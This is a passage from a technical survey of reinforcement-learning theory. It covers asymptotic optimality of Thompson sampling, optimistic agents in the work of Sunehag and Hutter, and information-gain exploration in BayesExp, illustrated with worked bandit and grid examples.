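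| Steps | Drawn | Arm | Rewards | $\mu$ | $\nu_1$ | $\nu_2$ | $\nu_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $\nu_1$ | a | 1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4–6 | $\nu_2$ | c | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7–9 | $\nu_3$ | b | 1, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 3/7 |
| 10–12 | $\mu$ | b | 1, 0, 1 | 9/19 | 1/19 | 0 | 9/19 |

In the first block the agent learns nothing, because arm a behaves the same way in all four bandits. In the second, the first pull of arm c refutes $\nu_2$, under which a reward was certain, but the agent pulls c twice more before it draws again. In the third, the rewards 1, 1, 0 have probability $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac14 = 9/64$ under $\mu$ and $\nu_3$ and $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 = 3/64$ under $\nu_1$. The weights of $\mu$, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_3$, which were 1/3 each, are therefore now in the ratio 9 : 3 : 9.

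Leike explains the method by sorting environments in a similar way. Some, like $\nu_2$, predict more reward than the agent can get in the true environment. When the agent draws one of these, it follows the plan that is best under that environment and earns less than predicted. Others, like $\nu_1$, predict too little reward, and following their plans may produce no evidence against them. That evidence comes from the blocks in which the agent draws an environment with a better plan and earns more than $\nu_1$ predicts. Such blocks keep occurring because the true environment retains its posterior weight. Leike says this argument is fairly easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, bad luck can make a good plan earn less than predicted, and the actual proof uses a different argument.

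The false environment $\nu_3$ never loses weight relative to $\mu$. The two differ only in arm d, which the agent never pulls because it is not the best arm in any of the four bandits. In the long run each has a weight of about 1/2. The agent pulls arm b whichever of the two it samples, since arm b is the best arm in both. The class also violates Ortega and Braun's consistency condition, because $\mu$ and $\nu_2$ are identical on arm b but have different best arms.

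In other classes, exploring only through optimal policies is inefficient. Suppose that arm d gave no reward but showed the agent which other arm was best. The agent would never pull it, because it only follows policies that are optimal for a known environment, where that information is worthless. Leike and colleagues cite a similar result by Lattimore and Szepesvári for a linear bandit, in which the most efficient way to explore includes actions the agent already knows to be suboptimal.

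### The theorem and its proof

Leike and colleagues' theorem states that, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson-sampling policy and values lie between 0 and 1. The class can be any countable class in which the true environment has positive prior weight. The theorem places no condition on the discount function beyond a finite total weight. With further assumptions it gives sublinear regret, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use it for games between several learning agents.

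The proof begins with the fact that the posterior settles down. By the agent's own lights, each weight is as likely to rise as to fall, in the sense that its expected change is zero. A process with this property is a martingale. In the bandit run, $\nu_1$ has weight 1/3 before step 7, and the mixture predicts a reward from arm b with probability 7/12. A reward would lower the weight to 1/7 and no reward would raise it to 3/5, and

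$$\tfrac{7}{12} \cdot \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{5}{12} \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} = \tfrac13.$$

A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. This holds under the mixture, and therefore also under $\mu$, because any event with probability zero under the mixture has probability zero under $\mu$.

The posterior weight of the true environment $\mu$ cannot converge to zero, because under $\mu$ the expected value of $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ never increases, and a nonnegative process with this property converges to a finite limit. The same property also implies that the probability of this weight ever falling below one hundredth of its prior value is at most 1/100. The limits of the posterior weights sum to 1, so a finite set of environments with positive limits, including $\mu$, eventually carries all but a small fraction of the posterior.

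Next, the survivors come to agree about what happens under the agent's own policy. By the merging theorem, if the data come from $\nu$, the distance between $\nu$ and the mixture under $\pi_T$ goes to zero. The average of this distance over the posterior is

$$F(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, D(\nu^{\pi_T}, \xi^{\pi_T} \mid h_{<t}).$$

Under the mixture, the expectation of $F$ is the prior-weighted sum of the expected distances, where each expectation is taken over data from the corresponding environment, so it goes to zero. The expectation of $F$ under $\mu$ is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large, so it also goes to zero. When $F$ is small, environments far from the mixture can have only a little posterior weight. The remaining environments are close to the mixture and therefore to each other.

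Agreement under $\pi_T$ is not yet enough. A Bayes-optimal agent's surviving hypotheses also agree about its own policy, and it can still be wrong about every other policy. The difference is that $\pi_T$ includes the optimal policies of all the survivors. At a step where the agent draws a new environment, it starts to follow $\pi^*_\nu$ with probability at least $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$. If two environments disagreed strongly about the results of $\pi^*_\nu$, they would therefore also disagree about the results of $\pi_T$. In symbols, for any $\mu$ and $\rho$,

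$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\; D_H(\mu^{\pi^*_\nu}, \rho^{\pi^*_\nu} \mid h_{<t}) \;\le\; D_H(\mu^{\pi_T}, \rho^{\pi_T} \mid h_{<t}),$$

where $D_H$ is the total variation distance over the coming block of $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. For example, if $\mu$ and $\rho$ differ by at most 0.001 under $\pi_T$ and $\nu$ has a weight of at least 0.05, they differ by at most 0.02 under $\pi^*_\nu$.

Now let $\rho$ be the survivor that the agent has just drawn, and apply the inequality twice, with $\nu = \mu$ and with $\nu = \rho$. The values of $\pi^*_\mu$ in the two environments then differ by at most some small $\kappa$, and so do the values of $\pi^*_\rho$. Here $\kappa$ is the distance over the block plus $\varepsilon_t$ for everything after it. With all values taken at $h_{<t}$,

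$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + \kappa \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho + \kappa \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 2\kappa.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The policy the agent has drawn is therefore within $2\kappa$ of optimal in the true environment. With a distance of 0.02 and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, $2\kappa$ is 0.06, and the agent loses at most another 0.01 by leaving $\pi^*_\rho$ at the end of the block. Since the survivors' weights stay above a positive number while $\varepsilon_t$ and the disagreement under $\pi_T$ go to zero, the bound also goes to zero. The probability of drawing anything other than a survivor that agrees with $\mu$ can also be made arbitrarily small. The gap therefore goes to zero in probability, and hence in mean.

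This argument covers the steps at which the agent draws a new environment. The theorem is stated for all steps, but the published proof has a weak point at steps inside a block. For these steps, Leike and colleagues use the probability of drawing the same environment twice in a row as a lower bound on the probability that the agent follows that environment's optimal policy. But the actions since the last draw are already evidence about which environment the agent drew. Wyeth and colleagues write the algorithm one action at a time, counting an environment only to the extent that its optimal policy would have produced the actions taken so far in the block. If an environment's optimal policy would have acted differently, the agent cannot be following that policy before the next draw, so the lower bound fails.

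Near-optimality at the start of a block does not close this gap. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a block of 44 steps, getting no reward in the last ten steps lowers the value at the start by less than 0.02, but can lower the value ten steps before the end by 0.65. Two surviving environments may agree on both of their optimal policies and still differ on how best to continue a plan that is optimal in only one of them. The proof does not establish what happens late in a block in such cases.

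### Why the agent is not strongly optimal

Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Their counterexample, developed with Stuart Armstrong, uses deterministic environments without traps. In the home state, action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent there. Action $\alpha$ takes it to a second state, from which $\beta$ leads back home without reward. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, a second $\alpha$ leads to a third state, and returning home from there takes one more step without reward. The environment $\nu_k$ behaves the same way until step $k$, after which taking $\alpha$ twice lets the agent reach a better state. The class contains $\nu_\infty$ and $\nu_k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the true environment is $\nu_\infty$.

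With probability one, the agent never stops testing the path, though the tests become rarer. For example, suppose $\nu_\infty$ has prior weight 1/2 and each $\nu_k$ has prior weight $1/(2k(k+1))$. A failed test at step $n$ rules out every $\nu_k$ with $k \le n$ and leaves a total weight of $1/(n+2)$ on the environments that unlock later. After a failed test at step 1,000, this weight is 1/1,002. It stays the same until the next test, because all remaining environments predict the same rewards for staying at home. But the path is already open in more and more of these environments as time passes. By step 1,000,000, almost all of the 1/1,002 is on environments where the optimal policy is to try the path, so about one draw in a thousand starts a new test.

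Each test puts the agent in a bad position. After the first $\alpha$, the best thing to do in $\nu_\infty$ is to go straight back, which has value

$$V^*_{\nu_\infty} = (1-\gamma)\big(0 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2} + \cdots\big) = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}.$$

But the agent keeps its sample and takes the second $\alpha$. It then gets no reward for at least two steps, so its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap is therefore at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, or 0.045 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A gap of this size occurs infinitely often with probability one, which rules out strong optimality.

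This is compatible with the theorem about the mean because tests become increasingly rare. Just before a draw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a test, the expected loss is tiny. After the first $\alpha$, the draw has already happened, so the loss is no longer averaged over its possible outcomes. Leike expects that an agent that draws at every step could be strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount function, but adds that drawing so often would be very inefficient in practice. In the example, such an agent would nearly always turn back after the first $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues later proved strong optimality for an agent that uses information gain instead of Thompson sampling.

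### Is it weakly optimal?

Cohen and colleagues call the agent weakly optimal but cite only the 2016 paper, which, like Leike's thesis, leaves the question open. They explain informally that the true environment keeps its weight, so the agent follows the optimal policy infinitely often and learns what it leads to. On their account, the agent also refutes any environment that implies something better is available once it tests that implication, and it eventually tests clearly worse policies less and less often. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) use only optimality in mean.

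The informal explanation is not a proof, because weak optimality depends on how much time the tests take up as well as how rare they are. Occasional long runs of bad steps can keep the time-average of the gap from going to zero, even if the agent is optimal in mean.

Such runs do occur when the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. An example uses the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$ and changes the earlier setup so that a test started at step $t$ takes $t$ steps without reward, while staying at home earns 1/4 per step. If the path is open, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after the test. Testing is then worth 1/2 and staying at home 1/4, so testing is optimal in every environment with an open path. The path is never open in $\nu_\infty$, but as before the agent tests it infinitely often with probability one. From step $t$ to step $1.5t$ of a test,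 at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight falls on steps without reward, so the agent's value is at least 1/16 below optimal. The time-average of this gap at step $1.5t$ is therefore at least about 1/48. This happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is not weakly optimal under this discount function.

Leike and colleagues cite the same effect to explain why their regret bound excludes linearly growing horizons. With such horizons, the agent may spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring, infinitely often. Leike's thesis proves a general impossibility theorem for these horizons, but it covers only deterministic policies and so does not directly apply to Thompson sampling. None of these works proves that the agent is weakly optimal for horizons that grow more slowly than its age, including the constant horizon of geometric discounting.

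### Uncountable classes and the missing rate

The proof needs a countable class because it needs the true environment $\mu$ to have positive prior weight. If a bandit's arm yields a reward with unknown probability $p$, and the prior is uniform over all numbers between 0 and 1, then every single value of $p$ has prior probability zero. Leike and colleagues explain that two steps of the proof then fail. One divides by the prior weight of $\mu$ to carry results from the mixture over to $\mu$. The other uses the smallest weight among the surviving environments as a lower bound on how often the agent follows their policies.

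The merging theorem fails here as well. If the true probability is $p$, then the long-run frequency of rewards is exactly $p$ with probability 1 in the true environment but with probability 0 under the mixture, so the total variation distance between the two distributions stays at 1. If the class contains only the computable values of $p$, each with a positive weight, it is countable and the proof applies. Thompson sampling can still work in uncountable classes. It achieves optimal regret in bandits with a continuous range of possible reward probabilities, but the proofs use other methods, which rely on the simple structure of bandits.

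The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, because the merging theorem gives none. The smallest weight among the survivors also depends on the history, so nobody can calculate it in advance. Leike and colleagues point out that any finite initial period is irrelevant to asymptotic optimality, so an optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy".

The wait can be very long even in a tiny class. If we remove $\nu_2$ from the four bandits, give $\nu_1$ a prior weight of $1 - 10^{-9}$ and split the rest equally between $\mu$ and $\nu_3$, the agent pulls arm a for about a billion blocks, on average, before it first tries arm b. None of those pulls changes the posterior. If a three-step block with arm b then gives three rewards, the odds against $\nu_1$ rise by a factor of only 27, and the next try is still about 37 million blocks away on average.

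## Optimism: acting on the most promising environment not yet ruled out

An optimistic agent acts on the most promising environment it has not yet ruled out, however unlikely that environment is. It therefore ignores the prior weights that can keep a Thompson-sampling agent from trying a better arm for a billion blocks. In the three-bandit class just described, the highest expected reward is 3/4 per pull, from arm b in $\mu$ and $\nu_3$, so an optimistic agent pulls arm b at the first step.

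Optimism was already a standard method for Markov decision processes, where an agent can keep a confidence interval for each transition probability and assume the most favourable values. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) extended it to arbitrary finite classes of environments. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) added better bounds, countable classes and a justification from decision theory.

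They use geometric discounting and do not normalise values, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the maximum value is 10. Values in this section are unnormalised unless stated otherwise.

### Finite classes of deterministic environments

In a deterministic environment each action has only one possible result, so a single wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis. The agent starts with a finite class that contains the true environment $\mu$ and repeats two instructions:

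1. Among all policies and all remaining environments, find the pair $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ with the highest value $V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h_{<t})$.
2. Follow $\pi^*$ and delete every environment that the results contradict, until they contradict $\nu^*$ itself.

Sunehag and Hutter proved that there is a step after which this agent is exactly optimal. Each time it has to choose a new pair, it has deleted at least one environment. The class is finite, so the agent eventually chooses a $\nu^*$ that the results never contradict. From then on it receives exactly the rewards that $\nu^*$ predicts. Their value was the highest available in any remaining environment, and $\mu$ is one of these, so no policy can do better in $\mu$:

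$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu = V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*} = \max_{\nu} V^*_\nu \ge V^*_\mu.$$

The hypothesis $\nu^*$ may still be false. It only has to be right about what happens under the policy the agent follows.

The argument also requires that $\nu^*$ remain the most promising environment at later steps. Suppose another remaining environment $\tilde\nu$ offered a higher value at some later step, under a policy $\tilde\pi$. Both environments correctly predicted the rewards received so far. Following $\pi^*$ up to that step and $\tilde\pi$ afterwards would therefore already have had a higher value in $\tilde\nu$ when the agent made its choice, and the agent would have chosen $\tilde\nu$ and this combined policy instead. This reasoning relies on geometric discounting, under which the relative weight of two future rewards doesn't change as they come closer. An agent that chooses a new environment and policy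 at every step has the same guarantee.

The earlier two-action example shows an advantage and a disadvantage of optimism. Action 0 always gives 1/2, and in $\nu_i$ action 1 gives 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on. Let the class contain $\nu_0, \dots, \nu_{1000}$ and $\nu_\infty$, in which action 1 always gives 0. At step 0, the optimistic agent takes action 1, because in $\nu_0$ this gives 1 at every step. If it gets 0, it rules out $\nu_0$. But in $\nu_1$ action 1 gives 1 at every step from then on, so the agent takes action 1 again, and so on. If action 1 starts to give 1 at step 1,000, the agent finds out immediately, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent in the original example stopped taking action 1 after at most ten tries. If action 1 always gives 0, the optimistic agent gets no reward for 1,001 steps, in which action 0 would have given it 500.5.

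With the original infinite class, an agent in $\nu_\infty$ would take action 1 forever and never receive a reward. At every step $t$, the class would still contain $\nu_t$, which predicts a reward of 1 from action 1.

### How many bad steps

The agent also has a bound on the number of steps at which it is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value. Let $\ell$ be the number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is at most $\varepsilon$, so that $\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma) \le \varepsilon$. If the current hypothesis survives the next $\ell$ steps, the agent receives the predicted rewards during those steps, and the rest can lower its value by at most $\varepsilon$. A larger gap is possible only in the $\ell$ steps before a contradiction. The results never contradict $\mu$, so there are at most $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ contradictions. This gives at most

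$$(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)\, \frac{\log\big(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

bad steps. For 10 environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fraction is $\log(100)/0.1 \approx 46$ and the bound is about 414 steps.

The bound on the number of bad steps depends only on the size of the class, but it does not limit when they occur. A false hypothesis might predict everything correctly until step 1,000,000 and then predict a large reward that never comes. The agent would be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal until shortly before that step. The size of the class alone therefore does not bound the time at which the agent becomes exactly optimal.

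In general, no agent can avoid the linear dependence on the number of environments. If exactly one of $N$ buttons gives a reward, the class has $N$ environments, and in the worst case any deterministic agent presses $N-1$ wrong buttons first. But many classes have more structure, and for them the bound can be far too high.

### Laws that predict part of an observation

Learning one fact about the world usually rules out many environments. Sunehag and Hutter express this with laws. They treat each observation, including its reward, as a list of features. Given the history and the next action, a law predicts some of the features and leaves the others open. A set of laws defines an environment if, in every situation, each feature has at least one law that predicts it and no two laws disagree.

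In their example, the agent always observes the same list of $m$ binary features but does not know which list it is. There are $2^m$ possible environments but only $2m$ laws, since each feature needs one law for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Every contradicted environment contains a contradicted law, so the agent can be wrong at most as many times as there are laws to refute. At most $|\mathcal{T}| - l$ laws can be refuted, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of laws and $l$ is the smallest number of laws that defines an environment, and this number replaces $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ in the bound. For $m = 20$, there are 1,048,576 environments but only 40 laws, and each environment uses 20 of them. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls from about 48 million bad steps to about 921.

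This example is even easier than the lower bound suggests, because the first observation shows the whole list. A harder case has 20 boxes, each of which always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0. There are again $2^{20}$ environments and 40 laws, but the agent can test only one box at a time. If it opens a box and gets 0, it deletes the half of the remaining environments in which that box gives 1. After 20 failures, it knows that every box gives 0. If it finds a box that gives 1, it keeps opening that box and never learns about the untested ones, because no environment gives more than 1 per step.

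Using laws does not change what the agent does. An environment is consistent with the history exactly when all its laws are, so deleting refuted laws leaves the same set of environments as deleting refuted environments. Laws help in the analysis, where we can count refuted laws instead of refuted environments. This requires that laws never disagree. Otherwise, an environment could follow a law in some situations and break it in others, and refuting the law would not refute the environment.

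### Stochastic environments

When rewards are random, a false environment may never become impossible. The stochastic version of the agent therefore uses a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1. It deletes an environment once the probability that environment assigns to the percepts so far falls below $z$ times the highest probability assigned to them by any environment in the class. It also has to choose a new pair at every step, because an environment can stop being the most promising one without being deleted.

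This rule can delete the true environment $\mu$. Suppose an arm gives a reward half the time in $\mu$ and three quarters of the time in a rival environment. After 12 rewards in a row, the rival's probability for the history is $(3/2)^{12} \approx 130$ times $\mu$'s. With $z = 0.01$, this exceeds the threshold $1/z = 100$, so the agent permanently deletes $\mu$. But under $\mu$, the ratio of a rival's probability to $\mu$'s starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/z$ is at most $z$. The agent therefore keeps $\mu$ forever with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, which is 0.91 for ten environments and $z = 0.01$. A smaller $z$ makes this mistake less likely, but the agent also keeps false environments for longer.

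If the agent keeps $\mu$, its gap to the optimal value goes to zero. For every other environment, either it becomes so improbable relative to $\mu$ that the agent deletes it, or its predictions under the agent's policy merge with those of $\mu$. Eventually the agent's value is nearly the same in all the remaining environments. The agent acts on the highest value available in any of them, which is at least $V^*_\mu$, so its value in $\mu$ is nearly that high too. The agent may act on a different environment at each step, which complicates the proof. Sunehag and Hutter therefore construct an environment that always behaves like the one currently in use, and show that the agent's value there is at least as high as the best value in any of the originals.

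Unlike in the deterministic case, the agent approaches the optimal value but may never reach it, and the guarantee holds only with high probability, which is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality requires. The theorem also does not bound the number of bad steps.

To get such a bound, Sunehag and Hutter borrow a deletion rule from Lattimore and colleagues, whose own agent is called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). MERL looks for two remaining environments that disagree strongly about the value of some policy, follows that policy for an effective horizon, and compares the rewards with both predictions. It keeps running totals of the errors and deletes an environment whose total is too large to be due to chance. Up to logarithmic factors, MERL makes on the order of

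$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3}$$

bad steps in a class of $N$ environments, and Lattimore and colleagues show that in general no agent can do better. For 10 environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is a million, before constants and logarithms, against 414 in the deterministic case. Sunehag and Hutter proved a bound of the same order for an optimistic agent that uses MERL's deletion rule, but only for $\gamma = 0$, where the agent cares only about the next reward. They conjecture that the result extends to all $\gamma$ below 1.

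Sunehag and Hutter also treat compact classes, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. If the designer accepts a fixed gap $\varepsilon$, the agent can work with finitely many representative environments. To bring the gap below every $\varepsilon$, the agent also has to keep all environments within a certain distance of those not yet ruled out, since otherwise it would probably rule out the true one. That distance shrinks over time, and Sunehag and Hutter assume that the designer can choose it so that the agent keeps the true environment with a known probability.

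### Adding environments gradually

An agent that considers all computable environments at once can keep acting forever on false predictions of high reward, as in the two-action example. Sunehag and Hutter's agent therefore starts with a few environments and adds others one at a time from a fixed list. A budget $N(t)$, which grows without bound, limits how fast it adds them. A step counts as unsure if the environments under consideration give different values for the policy the agent is about to follow. The agent adds the next environment only if fewer than $N(t)$ steps so far have been unsure and it has added at most $N(t)$ environments.

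For a countable class of deterministic environments, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if $N(t)/t$ goes to zero. Sunehag and Hutter prove this for $\gamma = 0$. For larger $\gamma$, each environment added after the true one can cause additional bad steps (at most about 92 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$), but the agent is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

The agent no longer reaches a point after which it makes no mistakes. It cannot know whether it has already added the true environment, so it has to keep adding environments, and each addition can mislead it. For the class of all computable deterministic environments, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about deterministic agents shows that no choice of budget could make the agent strongly optimal.

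The error bound also gains an unknown constant, the time until the agent adds the true environment. With $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$ and $\gamma = 0$, the agent makes at most about 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps, not counting those it makes before adding the true environment. But if the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, the agent adds it only after about a million steps. With $N(t) = \log_2 t$, the bound falls to about 20 mistakes, but the agent adds environment number 1,000 only after about $2^{1000}$ steps.

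For countable stochastic classes, the result is weaker still. Sunehag and Hutter assume that every environment on the list gives positive probability to everything that can happen in the true one, and that after any history some environment on the list is at least as promising as the true one. The agent then deletes nothing, and with probability one it eventually adds every environment on the list. The number of bad steps is at most the number of unsure steps plus a constant. But a new environment can set off an unsure period of any finite length, so the proof does not show that the proportion of bad steps goes to zero. These theorems do not establish even weak optimality for general countable stochastic classes, although Leike lists optimism among the ways to achieve asymptotic optimality.

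### Mixtures that never undervalue the truth

A Bayes-optimal agent can also behave optimistically if its prior leads it to expect enough. Sunehag and Hutter show that its gap goes to zero with probability one under two conditions. The mixture must give the true environment positive weight, and from some step on it must satisfy $V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$. The proof is short. By the merging theorem, the mixture learns to predict the agent's own value, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the agent eventually has

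$$V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu \;\ge\; V^*_\xi - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V^*_\mu - \varepsilon.$$

The Bayes-optimal agent in the two-action example violates the second condition. After it stops exploring, the mixture's value is 1/2 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the optimal value may be 1.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the condition with six states in a row, $s_1$ to $s_6$. The agent starts in $s_1$ and can move one state left or right. It gets a reward of 0 in $s_1$ and $-1$ in each of $s_2$ to $s_5$. In $s_6$ the reward is $+1$ in environment $\nu_1$ and $-1$ in $\nu_2$. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal prior weights. Walking to $s_6$ and staying there is worth

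$$\frac{2\gamma^4 - 1}{1 - \gamma} \approx 3.1$$

in $\nu_1$. In $\nu_2$, the agent finds $-1$ at the end and walks back, which costs it nine rewards of $-1$ and is worth about $-6.1$. The average is $-1.5$, and staying in $s_1$ is worth 0. The Bayes-optimal agent stays in $s_1$ forever, even if the true environment is $\nu_1$.

Suppose the class also contains an environment $\nu_3$ with a reward of 3 in $s_6$, and each of the three environments has a prior weight of 1/3. The walk is worth about 16.2 in $\nu_3$, which raises its average value to about 4.4. This is more than the optimal value in either $\nu_1$ or $\nu_2$, so the agent walks to $s_6$, sees the reward there and acts optimally from then on. Adding $\nu_3$ helps even if it is false, but the agent loses about 6.1 if the truth is $\nu_2$. An optimistic agent doesn't need $\nu_3$, because with only $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ in its class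 it picks $\nu_1$ and starts walking.

It is hard to choose one prior that is optimistic enough in every environment. *Optimistic AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proposes using several instead, for example one for each of several universal Turing machines. Each prior defines a mixture of environments, and at each step the agent acts on the mixture with the highest value. If every mixture in this finite set gives the true environment positive weight, the agent is optimistic enough as long as, from some step on, at least one mixture has a value at least as high as the true environment's. It need not be the same mixture at each step. Using several priors also makes the choice of Turing machine less arbitrary. A dogmatic prior that predicts disaster for any deviation can't by itself stop the agent from deviating, because the agent does so as soon as another prior gives deviating a higher value.

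Using several priors still does not solve the problem for all computable environments. The multiple-prior agent is deterministic, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it cannot be strongly optimal in all of them. If the priors are universal, each gives every computable environment positive weight. There must therefore be a computable environment in which all the priors underestimate the true value infinitely often.

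### Betting axioms that permit optimism

An optimistic agent does not maximise expected reward under any fixed belief, which is the usual standard of rational choice. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, had themselves derived that standard from axioms about betting. A bet $x$ specifies a reward, possibly negative, for each possible outcome, and $-x$ is the opposite side of the same bet. In 2015 they weakened the axioms to allow optimism:

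| | Strict axioms | Axioms for optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent finds every bet acceptable, rejectable or both | The agent finds every bet either acceptable or rejectable, never both |
| Opposite sides | It accepts $x$ exactly when it rejects $-x$ | If it rejects $x$, it accepts $-x$, but it may accept both |
| Combinations | It accepts sums and positive multiples of bets it accepts | It rejects sums and positive multiples of bets it rejects |
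| Certain results | It accepts a sure gain and does not reject it | It rejects a sure loss |

The strict axioms imply that the agent has a single probability distribution over outcomes, accepts bets with a positive expected value and rejects those with a negative one. An agent that chooses between whole policies this way is Bayes-optimal. The weaker axioms imply only that the agent has a set of distributions and accepts a bet if its expected value is positive under at least one of them. When there are several options, the agent computes each option's maximum expected value across the set and chooses the option with the highest maximum.

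Sunehag and Hutter compare options whose returns are known only to lie in certain intervals. An optimist prefers an option in $[0.2, 0.85]$ to one in $[0.7, 0.8]$ because its highest possible return is larger, even though its average return under a uniform belief is lower (0.525 versus 0.75). An optimist never takes an option in $[0, 0.3]$ when one in $[0.7, 0.8]$ is available. An agent with explicit exploration phases might, which is why Sunehag and Hutter call such phases irrational.

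The weaker axioms no longer protect the agent against combinations of bets that are certain to lose. Suppose the agent's set contains two probabilities of heads for a coin, 0.3 and 0.7. One bet wins 1 on heads and loses 1.5 on tails. Its expected value is $0.7 - 0.45 = 0.25$ under the second probability, so the agent accepts it. The agent also accepts the opposite bet, which wins 1 on tails and loses 1.5 on heads, because its expected value is 0.25 under the first probability. If it takes both bets on the same toss, it loses 0.5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

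Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent takes only one bet at a time and may have to accept a bet to see the outcome and learn from it. This reply is only partly successful, because someone who offered the two bets alternately on successive tosses would still win 0.25 per toss on average until the outcomes led the agent to drop one of its two probabilities. The defence therefore depends on the agent learning quickly enough to make up for such losses.

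They also limit the defence to agents that cannot plan far enough ahead. They consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can optimise the plan for its entire life, which practical agents are far from doing. One approximation of AIXI can use a discount factor of 0.99999, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, but its search looks ahead only to the end of the current game. Such an agent ignores the benefit that information would bring in the next thousand games, and optimism can make up for some of the missing exploration. This argument does not apply to AIXI itself, which already accounts for the entire discounted future.

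The axioms also do not favour optimism over pessimism. If we swap acceptance and rejection in the weaker axioms, the same proof gives a pessimistic agent, which accepts a bet only if every distribution in its set gives the bet a non-negative expected value. Sunehag and Hutter prefer optimism because an agent has to take risks to get the experience it learns from. In the two-action example, a pessimistic agent would plan for the environment in which action 1 never gives a reward, so it would take action 0 forever and never find out whether it was wrong.

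## BayesExp: exploring when there is enough left to learn

BayesExp explores when it expects to learn enough from doing so, whereas an optimistic agent tries an unfamiliar plan because the plan might yield high reward. Each time BayesExp explores, it does so for an effective horizon, and otherwise it acts like a Bayes-optimal agent. Two different agents have this name. One works for any countable class of environments and has an asymptotic guarantee, while the other works only for finite classes but has an explicit bound on the number of bad steps.

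### How much is left to learn

The entropy of the posterior measures how uncertain the agent is about its environment:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu) \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

It is 0 bits if one environment has all the weight and $\log_2 K$ bits if $K$ environments are equally likely. The information gain from some stretch of experience is the drop in entropy. The gain can be negative, since an observation that moves the weights of two environments from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1/2 each raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. But the expected gain is never negative. For a policy $\pi$ followed until step $m$, it equals

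$$V^{\pi,m}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t}).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected value, under the first distribution, of $\log_2$ of the ratio of the two probabilities. The same number is the expected divergence of the new posterior from the current one. In the two-armed bandit with its mirror image, one pull moves the weights from 1/2 each to 2/3 and 1/3, whichever reward the agent gets. Their entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.918, a gain of 0.082 bits.

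*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains why surprise would be a poor substitute for information gain. A percept can be improbable under the mixture because the agent is uncertain about the environment or because the environment is noisy. Suppose every environment in the class contains the same fair coin. Each toss then has a surprise of 1 bit, so an agent that looks for improbable percepts could watch the coin forever. The information gain is zero, because every environment assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. Deterministic environments have no noise, so the two measures lead to the same behaviour there.

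The agent's expected total information gain over its lifetime is at most the entropy of the prior, because gains from successive stretches of experience add up and entropy can't fall below zero. For the four equally likely bandits in the Thompson-sampling example, this bound is 2 bits.

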